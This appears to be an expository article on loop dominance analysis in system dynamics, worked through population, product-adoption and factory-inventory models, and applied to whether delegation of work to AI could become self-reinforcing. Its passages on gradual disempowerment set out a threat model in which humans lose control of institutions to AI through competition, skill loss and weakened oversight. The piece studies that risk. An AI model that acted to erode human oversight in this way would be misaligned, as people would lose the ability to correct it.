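# Loop dominance analysis and the point at which delegation to AI becomes self-reinforcing

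## Feedback loops, delegation to AI and three kinds of threshold

System dynamics is a method for studying how a company, an ecosystem or an economy changes over time. A modeller describes the system as a set of accumulating quantities and the causes that raise or lower each of them, then simulates it on a computer. Jay Forrester developed the method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the 1950s onward. Most such models contain many feedback loops, which are closed chains of cause and effect, and the type of behavior a model produces can change when one loop grows stronger relative to another. Loop dominance analysis is a family of techniques for finding which loops drive a simulated system at a given moment.

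Researchers could apply these techniques to delegation to AI, in which people hand over their tasks or decisions to AI systems. Some researchers expect competition to make delegation self-reinforcing. Each firm that delegates would give its rivals a reason to do the same, until the feedback loops that hold delegation back could no longer contain it. Loop dominance analysis seems well suited to finding that point, but the point can be defined in more than one way, and a technique may find it under one definition and miss it under another.

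### One stock and two loops

A country's population is a convenient first model, which Donella Meadows uses in *Thinking in Systems* (2009), an introduction to the field. The number of people is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. Births and deaths are flows, the rates at which the stock fills and drains. Stocks need not be physical. Meadows includes self-confidence and trust in public officials, and a worker's skill or the share of work that a firm delegates also fits the definition.

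A larger population has more births, which make it larger still. This is a reinforcing loop, a closed chain of causes that amplifies a change in any of its variables. It also amplifies decreases, since a shrinking population has fewer births. Deaths form a balancing loop, which counteracts a change, because a larger population has more deaths each year, and these reduce it.

Meadows gives roughly 21 births and 9 deaths a year for every 1,000 people in the world in 2007. Each additional person therefore adds about 0.021 births and 0.009 deaths a year. These figures measure the strength of the birth and death loops, which modellers call loop gain. Loop gain is the product of the sensitivities along a loop, and it measures how strongly a change feeds back to the variable where it began. These two loops are so short that each gain is a single number. In a loop that runs from customers to revenue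 to advertising and back to customers, modellers multiply the effects of all three links.

The difference between the two gains is 0.012 a year, so the population grows by 1.2 percent annually and doubles in about 58 years. If a disease raised deaths to 30 per 1,000, the population would shrink by 0.9 percent a year. The birth loop would be as strong as before, but the death loop would outweigh it. A loop, or a small set of loops, is dominant when it accounts for most of a system's behavior at a given time.

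Gain can also be defined as the size of a change after one trip around the loop divided by its original size. The threshold between growth and decline is then one. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, by Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, illustrates this with a sound system in which sound from the loudspeaker re-enters the microphone and comes back louder each time, building into a squeal. In the population example, dividing 21 births by 9 deaths gives about 2.3, the number of births an average person would account for before dying, so the population grows. Dividing 21 births by 30 deaths gives 0.7, so it shrinks. It matters which form an author uses, because a gain of 0.021 per year is far below one but still produces growth.

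### Linear approximation and eigenvalues

With constant birth and death rates the population model is linear, so doubling the population doubles both births and deaths. When real populations run short of food or space, births and deaths are no longer proportional to population. Richardson's *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity* works through the standard case, logistic growth, in which a population grows exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Reinforcing feedback dominates until the population reaches half the ceiling, and balancing feedback dominates from there on. Richardson also shows that a linear model with one stock cannot produce such a shift on its own, because its loops keep the same relative strength unless something outside the model changes a parameter, as the disease did.

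No general formula gives the behavior of a nonlinear model. In their review of the field, *Analytical methods for structural dominance analysis in system dynamics*, Kampmann and Oliva conclude that modellers will always have to simulate. But a small enough piece of any smooth curve looks straight, so a modeller can pick a point, replace every curved relationship in the model with its tangent there, and get a linear approximation that is accurate nearby.

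The behavior of a linear model is a sum of simple components, each with a number, its eigenvalue, that describes how it develops. A component grows exponentially if its eigenvalue is positive and fades if it is negative. Oscillation comes from a pair of complex eigenvalues, which are numbers with two parts. One part gives the speed of the swings, and the other determines whether they widen or die out. A model has as many eigenvalues as it has stocks, so a model with one stock cannot oscillate in this way, but a model with two, such as predators and prey, can.

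The simple population model has one stock and so one eigenvalue. Its value is 0.012 a year, the sum of the positive gain of the births loop and the negative gain of the deaths loop. In logistic growth, the eigenvalue depends on where the modeller takes the tangent. It is positive for a small population, zero at half the ceiling and negative above that. This matches Richardson's account of dominance exactly, but only because there is one stock. In a model with dozens of stocks, each eigenvalue mixes the effects of many loops, and working out how much each loop contributes is a separate area of study. The approximation also holds only near the chosen point, so the modeller has to compute new eigenvalues once the system has moved some distance away.

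### Why delegation might feed on itself

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. They think economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Labor has received about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending, which people pay for largely out of wages, makes up about 70 percent. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than deliberate steering to keep institutions serving human interests, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without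 it.

A government's dependence on its citizens is a balancing loop in system dynamics terms. A government that neglects its citizens loses revenue and cooperation, which gives it a reason to change course. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a sign of what happens when this loop is weak. These states live on income such as oil revenue and rely less on taxes, so their governments have more freedom to ignore the public.

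Competition would weaken the loop elsewhere. As AI systems improve, a firm that keeps strict human oversight of them would make slower and worse decisions than a rival that cedes control to them, and it might become uncompetitive. States face the same pressure from other states, especially in military affairs. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because those who refuse to delegate eventually lose their place to those who delegate.

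Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that grow rich on AI can spend their money on shaping policy and public opinion, which could weaken the state's ability to regulate firms and voters' ability to restrain the state. They also think that efforts to fix the problem can move it elsewhere. For example, if a state supports citizens who have lost their wages, they come to depend on the state as it stops needing them.

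*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. This is a serious point for modellers. If AI systems keep getting better and cheaper, delegation will rise even where no loop amplifies it, and for years the rise could look the same as a self-reinforcing one. Meadows advises anyone who meets a scenario to ask what is driving the driving factors, and modellers of delegation have to answer that question before they can conclude much from their loops.

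Such a model needs several reinforcing loops. The one closest to Kulveit and colleagues' argument comes from competition. A firm delegates to AI and gains an edge, its rivals copy it, the edge disappears, and the firm has to delegate more to get it back. Another loop comes from loss of skill. In *The Cognitive Divergence*, Eliav (2026) describes a professional who asks an AI assistant for a two-sentence reply declining a meeting, which would take thirty seconds at most to write. Eliav hypothesizes that people who do this routinely get less practice, find the work harder, and delegate more of it, and calls for long-term studies of this loop. Kulveit and colleagues add that expectations alone may be enough, because employers and students stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace.

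Another loop erodes oversight. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), this loop works through legitimacy. Decisions by an AI system appear most objective in fields too complex for anyone to check, so trust in the system is highest where oversight is weakest. The same paper describes losses of influence in economics, politics and culture that aggravate one another, and calls the process "negative feedback". This is a reinforcing loop, whereas system dynamics reserves that term for balancing loops.

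Several factors restrain delegation to AI. As people hand over more work, they notice more mistakes, and some of them take the work back. Liability makes delegation more expensive when harmed customers sue or insurers charge more. Regulators may require human oversight of critical decisions or tax AI revenue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the value it sacrifices, and a country that holds back alone may fall behind. Finally, people delegate only the work they trust a machine to do.

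The two groups of loops interact. The loss of skill that speeds up delegation also weakens error correction, one of the main restraints on it, because people can correct errors only if they can still recognize them. Trust may have a similar effect if it rises where checking becomes impossible. Meadows writes that every balancing loop has a breakdown point, where other loops pull a stock away from its goal harder than the balancing loop can pull it back. The fear is that the loops restraining delegation have such a point too, and Kulveit and colleagues list searching for "key thresholds or tipping points" among their research priorities.

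### What "taking over" could mean

The point at which delegation becomes self-reinforcing could be a dominance shift, the moment at which a different loop or set of loops becomes dominant. Meadows gives the example of a furnace in a leaky house. On a very cold night the furnace cannot keep up, heat loss to the outside dominates, and the rooms cool down. In the morning the air outside warms, the furnace dominates again, and the house returns to its starting temperature. Dominance has shifted twice with no lasting effect. A loop can also dominate one stock but not another. Ford (2019), in *A system dynamics glossary*, defines dominance as the power to determine the behavior of a part of a system. In delegation, a dominance shift would mean that rivals' adoption and loss of skill had begun to affect the share of work delegated more than errors, liability and the other restraints did. A bad run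 of errors might reverse the shift within a year.

Or it could mean that the system crosses a basin boundary, the line between starting states that lead to one long-run outcome and those that lead to another. *Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a chair. If you lean back a little, the chair returns upright, but if you lean past its balance point, you fall. At the balance point, a small nudge can send the chair either way, even if nothing about the chair or the room changes. The chair moves slowly near that point, so its speed is a poor guide to where it will end up. Similarly, an organization could drift toward full dependence on AI after a temporary push, such as a staff shortage, carried it over the boundary.

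Even that need not be permanent, since a strong enough push can move a system back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, uses a stricter condition for permanent disempowerment, which is that people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control does not meet this condition.

A bifurcation is a parameter value at which a long-run outcome appears, disappears or changes stability. Lenton and colleagues give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, whose surface sinks into warmer air as it melts, causing more melting. Beyond some level of global warming, the ice sheet can no longer hold its size and shrinks until little or nothing is left. Bringing it back would require cooling below the old temperature. For delegation, the parameter might be the cost advantage of AI over human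 labor. Below some value, firms could settle at a mixture of human and AI work. Above it, the mixture would no longer be stable, and firms would move to full delegation whatever mixture they started with.

A system can also tip because conditions change too fast. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) shows that a system may leave its stable state even though that state never disappears. The stable state moves as conditions change, and if the system lags too far behind, it may fall outside the basin. Lenton and colleagues mention power grids, where controllers can meet a gradual rise in demand, but a rise faster than they expect may cause a blackout. An improvement in AI that organizations could absorb over twenty years might therefore tip them if it arrived in two, and a search for bifurcations alone would miss this kind of tipping.

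Research on tipping points often ties them closely to shifts in loop dominance. Abrams and colleagues define a tipping point as the place where reinforcing feedbacks become dominant over balancing ones and drive self-propelling change that is often hard to reverse. *Positive tipping points* (Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes reinforcing feedbacks that "overwhelm" balancing ones. This is a reasonable account of causes, but finding a dominance shift does not necessarily mean finding a tipping point. Lenton and colleagues caution that only a small subset of reinforcing loops ever become strong enough to sustain change by themselves.

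Richardson's own example shows how far apart a shift in loop dominance and a basin boundary can be. In it, a whale population reproduces fastest per head at middling numbers, and people harvest a fixed fraction each year. The population has a large stable size and, well below that, a critical size under which it dies out. This critical size is the basin boundary. As the population falls from its stable size, balancing feedback dominates at first, and each further loss speeds up recovery. Dominance then shifts to reinforcing feedback, and each further loss slows recovery. The population still recovers as long as it stays above the critical size, so treating the dominance shift as the point of no return would mean giving up on the whales too early.

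As the harvest rises, the stable size and the critical size approach each other, with the dominance shift always between them, until all three meet and the stable population disappears. The dominance shift therefore correctly locates the threshold at this bifurcation. Richardson conjectures that all bifurcations in continuous systems arise in this way, at equilibria where dominance can shift, but acknowledges that generalizing from one example is risky. The example also has only one stock, whereas a model of delegation would need stocks for at least skill, oversight and adoption. The following sections therefore test, on increasingly complex models, whether a method that finds dominance shifts also finds basin boundaries and bifurcations.

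## A product spreading through a market: pathway methods

When a product spreads by word of mouth, each person who adopts it talks to others, and some of them adopt it too. At first, nearly everyone an adopter meets is a potential customer. Later, most of them already have the product, and sales slow down. If x people in a market of N have adopted the product, the number of new adopters per year is

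growth = r·x·(1 − x/N)

Here r is the number of people each adopter would win over in a year if nobody else had the product, and 1 − x/N is the share of the market that has not yet adopted it. This is the same logistic growth as in the previous section. The model has only one stock and two loops, and modellers agree on how it behaves, so they often use it to test a method of loop dominance analysis before applying the method to harder models.

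### Two loops and the halfway point

In 1984 Richardson proposed defining the polarity of feedback, which is whether it reinforces or balances, by how a small increase in a stock affects the stock's own net flow. In calculus, this is the sign of the derivative of the net flow with respect to the stock. Reinforcing feedback dominates when the derivative is positive, as when extra adopters speed up adoption, and balancing feedback dominates when it is negative, as when they slow adoption down.

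In the adoption model, the derivative is

r(1 − x/N) − r·x/N

The term r(1 − x/N) is the gain of the reinforcing loop, because an extra adopter persuades more people to adopt. The term r·x/N is the size of the balancing loop's gain, because an extra adopter also leaves one fewer person to persuade. The following numbers are for a market of one million people and an r of 1.5 a year.

| Adopters | New adopters per year | Reinforcing gain | Balancing gain |
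|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 135,000 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
| 300,000 | 315,000 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| 500,000 | 375,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 700,000 | 315,000 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| 900,000 | 135,000 | 0.15 | 1.35 |

The reinforcing and balancing loops have equal gains when the product reaches half the market. The reinforcing loop dominates from the first adopter until that point, when the balancing loop overtakes it and growth begins to slow. The halfway point is neither a basin boundary nor a bifurcation, because the product ends up with the whole market whether it starts with one adopter or 900,000. Anyone who waited for the shift in dominance before trying to stop the product would be far too late.

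Richardson's definition also covers markets that fill up in other ways. If each adopter wins f(x) new adopters a year, dominance shifts where f′(x) = −f(x)/x. At that point, one percent more adopters means each wins one percent fewer new ones. But the definition identifies only shifts between reinforcing and balancing feedback. Richardson acknowledges that one balancing loop can take over from another without changing the sign.

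The definition also explains why some reinforcing loops never sustain growth. When a government spends more, households earn more and spend part of the extra income, which becomes income for other households. If they spend 80 percent of it, each extra dollar of government spending eventually raises income by five dollars, and then the rise stops. Economists call this the multiplier, and modellers used to describe it as a reinforcing loop with a gain below one. Richardson points out that the usual model also contains a balancing loop, because average income adjusts toward current income. The combined derivative is (c − 1)/T, where c is the share of income that households spend and T is the adjustment time. Since c is below one, balancing feedback always dominates. A reinforcing loop can therefore multiply the effect of an outside push without sustaining growth, and imitation among firms that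 delegate to AI could work the same way.

### Switching a loop off

Modellers have long investigated loops by switching one off, running the simulation again and seeing what changes. Ford's *A Behavioral Approach to Feedback Loop Dominance Analysis* turned this into a formal test in 1999. The test classifies a variable's behavior only by the speed at which it changes. The pattern is linear if the speed stays constant, exponential if it rises and logarithmic if it falls. The modeller chooses a variable and a period in which it follows one pattern, then switches off a loop and simulates the same period again. If the pattern changes, the loop dominated that variable during that period.

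The modeller can switch off the reinforcing loop in the adoption model by freezing the number of adopters who spread the word while the market keeps filling up. Growth then slows. Freezing the remaining share of the market instead switches off the balancing loop, and growth then accelerates without limit. Without either freeze, growth accelerates until the halfway point and slows afterward, so only freezing the adopters changes the pattern before that point, and only freezing the remaining market changes it after.

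Sato (2017), in *Dominance Analysis Using Pathway Force Decomposition*, ran this test on a logistic model that starts at 1 and levels off at 100. Growth in this model stops accelerating around time 46. Sato switched off each loop at time 10 and again at time 50, and the results matched Richardson's.

The results were less clear when Sato started the population above its ceiling, as when a herd has outgrown its pasture. The herd then shrinks, quickly at first and more slowly later. Switching off either loop alone left this pattern unchanged, but switching off both altered it. Ford calls this shadow dominance. Each loop can produce the pattern without the other, so a test that switches off one loop at a time misses both. The reinforcing loop can slow the decline because the factor 1 − x/N is negative above the ceiling, which reverses the loop's effect.

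Sato then wrote the same equation as r·x − (r/N)·x², with growth and losses as separate terms, and applied a stricter criterion: a causal path dominates only if removing it would reverse the acceleration (necessary) and it outweighs all opposing paths (sufficient). For a population above its ceiling, the balancing loop now dominated alone, even though the population followed the same curve as before. The result of a dominance analysis therefore depends partly on which causes the modeller believes are at work.

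Ford acknowledges that fully confirming a result with his method can require testing many combinations of loops, which becomes difficult in large models. He also notes that there may be more than one way to switch off a loop, and each may lead to different behavior. *An Extension of Loop Deactivation in the Behavioral Method* addresses the related problem of loops that have no variable or link of their own to freeze. *Generalised Loop Deactivation Method* describes a fully automated version of the test.

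### Following the strongest path

The pathway participation metric, which Mojtahedzadeh developed in a 1996 thesis at the University at Albany, does not require switching anything off. The modeller calculates how much each causal path contributes to a stock's acceleration. Kampmann and Oliva explain the calculation, which starts by dividing the stock's acceleration (its second derivative over time) by its speed (its first derivative). For the adoption model, this gives

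acceleration ÷ speed = r(1 − x/N) − r·x/N

These are the same two gains as before. The modeller then divides each by their combined size, r. The reinforcing loop's share is the fraction of the market that has not yet adopted, and the balancing loop's share is the fraction that has. At 300,000 adopters, the reinforcing loop accounts for 70 percent and the balancing loop for 30 percent.

In a model with more stocks, the contribution of a stock y to a stock x is

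(sensitivity of x's net flow to y) × (speed of y ÷ speed of x)

A stock that barely changes therefore contributes little, however sensitive x is to it. The modeller picks the path with the largest contribution that has the same sign as the total, then repeats the calculation at the stock where that path starts. The search ends when it returns to a stock it has already visited, which closes a loop, or when it reaches a variable from outside the model.

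Many versions of the adoption model have a second stock for potential adopters, who leave it when they adopt the product. Before the halfway point, the largest matching path into the stock of adopters starts at that same stock, so this path forms the reinforcing loop. After that point, the largest matching path starts at the stock of potential adopters. The modeller then traces the paths into that stock and finds that the largest matching one starts at the stock itself, since a smaller pool of potential adopters loses fewer people each year. The search ends with a balancing loop around the potential adopters and a path from there to the adopters.

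Even for a model this small, there is some disagreement about how to describe the loops. Hayward (2012), in *Model Behavior and the Strengths of Causal Loops*, argued that the adopters' growth slows because of a hidden loop through both stocks, which the usual diagram does not show. Hayward (2020), in *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure of Feedback*, preferred to treat the slowdown as an effect of the potential adopters' own loop on the adopter stock. Both explanations give the same calculated strengths.

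Kampmann and Oliva object that the search follows only one path at each step. Two balancing loops may together outweigh a reinforcing loop that is stronger than either of them, in which case the search would identify only the larger balancing loop. It might also miss a longer path with a larger total effect. They suggest ranking all the paths by the size of their effect instead of choosing one.

Hayward and Boswell (2014), in *Model behaviour and the concept of loop impact*, offer a similar remedy. They keep the contributions in their original units, such as 1.05 per year, and call them loop impacts. An algorithm then searches for the loop or combination of loops that explains the stock's behavior at each moment. A modeller can do this in ordinary simulation software by adding equations to the model.

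The adoption model shows why combinations of loops matter once some people abandon the product. Suppose r is still 1.5 a year and 0.3 of the adopters abandon the product each year. These figures are illustrative, but their five-to-one ratio matches that in Hayward's model of a business district, where firms construct and demolish buildings. Abandonment adds a second balancing loop with a constant impact of 0.3. The product now levels off at 80 percent of the market, and growth starts to slow at 40 percent. Between 40 and 50 percent, neither balancing loop alone outweighs the reinforcing loop, but the two together do. Above 50 percent, market saturation alone outweighs it.

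Sato compared the methods on a model with these same three loops. In the middle phase, each balancing loop is dominant under Ford's test, because switching off either one makes growth accelerate again. Under loop impact, the two are dominant as a pair. Under Sato's criterion, neither is dominant alone, because each is necessary but not sufficient, but the pair is. These results are compatible, but they could easily seem to conflict to a reader who sees only the names of the dominant loops.

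A loop can have a large effect on where a system ends up without ever being dominant, because dominance concerns whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. In this example, abandonment never dominates alone, yet it leaves a fifth of the market without the product. Hayward makes the same point about demolition, which matters only briefly in the dominance analysis but permanently lowers the number of buildings.

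Abandonment also determines whether the product takes off. When adopters are few, the reinforcing impact is about 1.5 and saturation hardly matters. If the abandonment rate were above 1.5 a year, balancing feedback would dominate from the beginning and the product would disappear. As the abandonment rate rises toward 1.5, the final level and the point of the dominance shift both fall to zero. This is a bifurcation, and in this model it coincides with a dominance shift, as Richardson conjectured. In a growing market, however, an observer would see the shift at 40 percent, which gives no warning of the bifurcation unless the abandonment rate changes.

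### One number for each loop

A loop that passes through five stocks has five loop impacts, one for each stock, and a full description of the loop needs all five. Hayward tried averaging their sizes to get a single number for the loop, but concluded that this made it less clear how the loop affects the behavior of any particular stock.

*Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein, 2019) takes a different approach. Its method, Loops That Matter, has been available in the commercial simulation program Stella since 2020. It starts by giving every causal link a link score, which measures how much of the change in one variable came from the change in another. In one of the paper's examples, z = 2x + y. When x rises from 5 to 7 and y from 4 to 5, z rises from 14 to 19. If only x had changed, z would have risen by 4, so the link from x to z has a score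 of 4/5 and the link from y to z has a score of 1/5. A link has a negative score if an increase in the cause lowers the effect.

A loop's score is the product of the scores of its links. If one variable in the loop does not change, its links have a score of zero, and so does the loop. To compare loops, the modeller divides each loop score by the sum of the absolute values of all the loop scores. The result is a relative loop score between −1 and 1, whose sign shows whether the loop is reinforcing or balancing. A loop or set of loops is dominant if it accounts for at least half of that sum.

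Schoenberg and colleagues tested the method on a variant of the Bass diffusion model, which marketers use to study how new products spread. Their market has one million people, one of whom has adopted the product at the start. Each person meets 100 others a year, and 1.5 percent of the meetings between an adopter and a potential adopter lead to an adoption, so r is 1.5. Most of the link scores are always 1 or −1, because most variables have only one cause. The shift in dominance comes from the two links through which the number of adopters and the share of people who are still potential adopters determine how many meetings could lead to an adoption.

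The reinforcing loop's relative score is 1.000 at time 1 and zero at time 15. It falls from 0.512 at time 9.5625 to 0.488 at time 9.625, and adoption stops accelerating between those two times. An exact solution of the equation reaches half the market earlier, at about time 9.2. The simulation lags because it updates the number of adopters only once every sixteenth of a year.

The loop scores are hard to interpret near the shift. At time 9.5625, they are 9,806 for the reinforcing loop and −9,358 for the balancing loop. One step later, they are 10.41 and −10.91. The scores can become very large because calculating a link score involves dividing by the total change in a variable, and the number of promising meetings barely changes at its peak. Both loops have strong effects in opposite directions, and only the relative size of their scores is informative.

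The original method had a flaw that this test could not reveal. Its scores could change when a modeller combined two flows into one, even though the stock behaved the same. *Improving Loops that Matter*, by Schoenberg, Hayward and Eberlein, describes a stock whose inflow rises from 5 to 10 while its outflow rises from 4 to 5. The original formula for the link from a flow to a stock divided the flow by the net flow, which is 5 at the end, so the inflow scored 2 and the outflow 1. If the modeller instead combines the two into a single net flow, which rises from 1 to 5, the inflow accounts for 5/4 of the change in the net flow and the outflow for 1/4. The inflow is then five times as important as the outflow, rather than twice as important.

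This can move a dominance shift. In the adoption model with abandonment, growth is already slowing when the product has 450,000 adopters. At that point the original formula still gives the reinforcing loop 53 percent of the total if adoption and abandonment are separate flows, but 46 percent if they form one net flow. The modeller would find the shift at 50 percent of the market with separate flows and at 40 percent with a net flow, just because of how they drew the diagram.

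The repaired formula divides the change in each flow by the change in the net flow, so both versions give the second result. With this repair, a link score between two stocks is, apart from its sign, the loop impact multiplied by the ratio of the target stock's speed to its acceleration. In a model with one stock, this ratio is the same for every loop and cancels out of the relative scores, so Loops That Matter and the pathway participation metric give identical percentages. On the adoption model, both compare r(1 − x/N) with r·x/N. They can differ when a loop passes through several stocks, as in the factory model of the next section.

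The revised method is still sensitive to causal structure, as a modeller would want. In their revision, Schoenberg and colleagues simulated a population of animals that levels off because crowding raises the death rate. Births dominated until time 29. Crowding and natural deaths were then jointly dominant until time 31.5, when crowding became dominant on its own. They then built a model in which crowding lowers births instead, choosing equations that gave exactly the same population path. The shift still came at time 29, but the births loop had a lower relative score throughout. Because the paths were identical, they could not have told which model was right from even a perfect record of the population. Similarly, a chart of how many firms have delegated work to AI can show when growth stopped accelerating, but not which loops were responsible.

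### Oscillation, outside causes and equilibrium

The most serious objection to the pathway participation metric concerns systems that oscillate. A stock that rises and falls in a regular wave alternates between speeding up and slowing down, so the sign of the metric keeps changing. Kampmann and Oliva point out that dominance therefore appears to shift constantly between reinforcing and balancing loops, even if the loops and their strengths never change. The calculation also divides by the stock's rate of change, which is zero at every peak and trough. They consider this a minor problem, since a modeller can look at the signs without dividing, but they regard the problem with oscillation as a significant limitation.

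Mojtahedzadeh later replied by deriving measures of frequency and stability from the metric's values at particular points in a cycle. Loops That Matter avoids the problem differently, because the sign of a loop score depends on the loop's structure, not on whether the stock is speeding up. In the revision, Schoenberg and colleagues tested this on two stocks that oscillate. One loop connects the stocks, a balancing loop acts on one of them, and a reinforcing loop acts on the other. The connecting loop had the highest average score, at 44 percent. The balancing loop averaged 32 percent and the reinforcing loop 24 percent, and the oscillations died out.

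They then strengthened the reinforcing loop. When its average score equaled the balancing loop's, at 28 percent each, the waves stayed the same size. When it rose to 32 percent, against 26 for the balancing loop, the waves grew. The point of equality is a threshold, where the system's resting point changes from stable to unstable. The modeller can find it only by averaging over a cycle, because within each cycle the scores of the two smaller loops rise and fall sharply. Each loop briefly accounts for nearly all of the behavior whether the waves are growing or dying out, so a momentary shift in dominance is not evidence of a threshold here.

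Another difficulty arises when the cause of a trend is outside the loop. Hayward describes two models in which a stock keeps moving toward a target. In one, the target rises because the stock rises, so they form a reinforcing loop. In the other, the target grows regardless of the stock. In both models, the stock's growth can slow at first and then accelerate. The formula for its acceleration also contains a term for the target's influence in both.

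The same ambiguity affects models of delegation. If the target is the share of work that is profitable to delegate, either rivals' adoption or cheaper AI could raise it. The pathway search can distinguish these cases by tracing the target's growth back to its origin, but only if the modeller has included the right cause. Schoenberg and colleagues acknowledge that Loops That Matter focuses entirely on behavior that feedback generates, and they recommend loop impact for models in which outside forces matter more.

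Schoenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot measure loop dominance at equilibrium. If births equal deaths, the population does not change, and both loops score zero by definition, however strong they are. Software could make tiny changes to the variables and measure the effects, but the researchers consider this unsatisfactory, partly because some models contain variables that make sense only as whole numbers. They suggest that the modeller instead disturb the system, for example with a sudden step in one of its inputs.

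This limitation matters for delegation because an organization might keep a steady mixture of human and AI work for years while the loops that maintain it weaken, and its loop scores would be zero throughout. Richardson's derivative avoids this problem because it can be nonzero even when nothing is changing. In the original adoption model, without abandonment, it equals r when nobody has adopted the product and −r when everybody has, so the empty market is unstable and the full one is stable. In a model with several stocks, the eigenvalues of the linear approximation provide the same information.

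## A factory's inventory and workforce: eigenvalue elasticity analysis

A factory that keeps finished goods in stock has to adjust its workforce when sales change. Managers hire when stock runs low, often find they have too many workers once it recovers, and then cut jobs, so inventory and employment rise and fall in waves. System dynamicists have demonstrated all the main methods of loop dominance analysis on a small model of this cycle. The model is particularly well suited to eigenvalue elasticity analysis, in which the modeller calculates how much each of the system's eigenvalues would change if a loop became slightly stronger.

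### A rise in demand

Hayward and Roach, in *A Comparison of Loop Dominance Methods*, use a version in which each worker makes 2 units a month. The factory sells 100 units a month, employs 50 people and aims to keep 100 units in stock. In month 5, demand rises to 110 units a month and stays there. If I is the inventory and W the workforce, then

change in inventory per month = 2W − demand

change in workforce per month = (desired workforce − W)/4

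desired workforce = [expected demand + (100 − I)/2]/2

The 4 in the second equation is the hiring time in months, so each month managers close a quarter of the gap between the desired and actual workforce. In the third equation, they plan to make up any inventory shortfall over two months, the inventory correction time. The final division by 2 converts units into workers. Expected demand is a third stock, which moves toward actual demand with an adjustment time of two months.

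In the solution to these equations, inventory keeps falling for about four months, until the factory has 55 workers, enough to meet the new demand. Only 76 units are left by then, so managers go on hiring to rebuild the stock. Employment peaks at nearly 58 in month 13, and inventory overshoots to 107 units in month 19. The oscillations then die out, leaving 55 workers and 100 units.

Two loops produce this behavior. In the workforce loop, each new worker narrows the gap between desired and actual employment, which slows further hiring. In the inventory loop, extra workers make more goods, inventory rises, and managers want fewer workers. Both loops are balancing, and Hayward and Roach point out that although the model has no reinforcing loop, workforce growth sometimes accelerates. Accelerating growth is a sign of reinforcing feedback in a model with one stock and no outside influences, but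 not in a model with two stocks. Likewise, accelerating growth in the share of work that firms delegate to AI would not be a sign of reinforcing feedback.

### Eigenvalues from loop gains

The modeller first finds how sensitive each stock's rate of change is to each stock. The factory's equations are linear, so these sensitivities are constant.

| | One more unit of inventory | One more worker |
|---|---|---|
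| Change in inventory per month | 0 | +2 |
| Change in workforce per month | −1/16 | −1/4 |

The workforce loop's gain is the −1/4 in the bottom row. The inventory loop passes through both stocks, so its gain is the product 2 × (−1/16), or −1/8. The first gain is a rate per month and the second a rate per month squared, so comparing their sizes does not show which loop is dominant. In the adoption model, both loops ran through a single stock, so their gains could be compared directly.

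The next step is to calculate the eigenvalues. Gonçalves (2008), in *Behavior Modes, Pathways and Overall Trajectories*, writes them directly in terms of the loop gains. If a is the gain of the workforce loop and b that of the inventory loop, they are

λ = a/2 ± ½√(a² + 4b)

With a = −1/4 and b = −1/8, the number under the root is −0.4375. Its square root is imaginary, so the system oscillates. The eigenvalues are −0.125 ± 0.331i. The real part means the waves shrink at a rate of 0.125 a month, halving in size every five and a half months. The imaginary part is the frequency, and dividing 2π by 0.331 gives a cycle of about 19 months.

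Expected demand influences the other two stocks, but they do not influence it. It therefore has its own eigenvalue, −0.5, which neither of the two main loops affects. Hayward and Roach treat expected demand as an outside input for this reason.

The eigenvalues are the same in month 4, when sales match production and nothing is changing, so they show how the factory would respond to a disturbance before one happens.

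### Making a loop one percent stronger

The last step is to calculate the eigenvalue elasticities, which are the percentage changes in an eigenvalue when a loop becomes one percent stronger. Because these eigenvalues are complex, it is easier to treat the frequency and the damping separately. The square of the frequency is

|b| − a²/4 = 0.125 − 0.0156 = 0.1094

If the inventory loop becomes one percent stronger, the oscillation frequency rises by 0.57 percent, an elasticity of 0.57. The same change to the workforce loop lowers the frequency by 0.14 percent, an elasticity of −0.14, so the inventory loop has the larger effect on how fast the system oscillates. The oscillations die out at a rate of |a|/2, which depends only on the workforce loop.

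Hayward and Roach caution that the inventory loop's larger influence on frequency depends on the chosen parameters. If managers took twelve months to correct inventory instead of two, the frequency would have an elasticity of 2 to the inventory loop and −3 to the workforce loop.

If the managers try to calm the system by correcting inventory in one month instead of two, the gain of the inventory loop doubles. The cycle shortens from 19 months to 13, but the waves still fade at the same rate per month. Each wave has less time to shrink before the next one starts, so it is about 20 percent as large as the one before, compared with 9 percent under the slower policy. The inventory loop has no effect on damping per month but a considerable effect on damping per cycle, so a modeller has to say which of the two an elasticity refers to.

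The example also shows that elasticities are accurate only for small changes. By linear extrapolation from an elasticity of 0.57, doubling the gain of the inventory loop would raise the frequency by 57 percent, but the actual increase is 46 percent.

Hiring time is harder to interpret because it affects both loops. Hiring one percent faster strengthens both by one percent, which raises the frequency by 0.43 percent and the damping rate by one percent. No single decision strengthens the workforce loop alone, because managers would have to hire faster and also correct inventory more slowly.

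### Choosing which loops to measure

Nathan Forrester brought eigenvalue elasticities into system dynamics in his MIT doctoral thesis, *A dynamic synthesis of basic macroeconomic theory* (1982), while studying policies to stabilize the economy. Gonçalves traces the underlying idea to Pérez-Arriaga's work a year earlier. In *Eigenvalue Analysis of Dominant Feedback Loops* (1983), Forrester proposed using the elasticities to rank loops by their importance to each mode, or component, of a system's behavior. He expected this to replace trial-and-error simulation, which he considered slow and prone to error.

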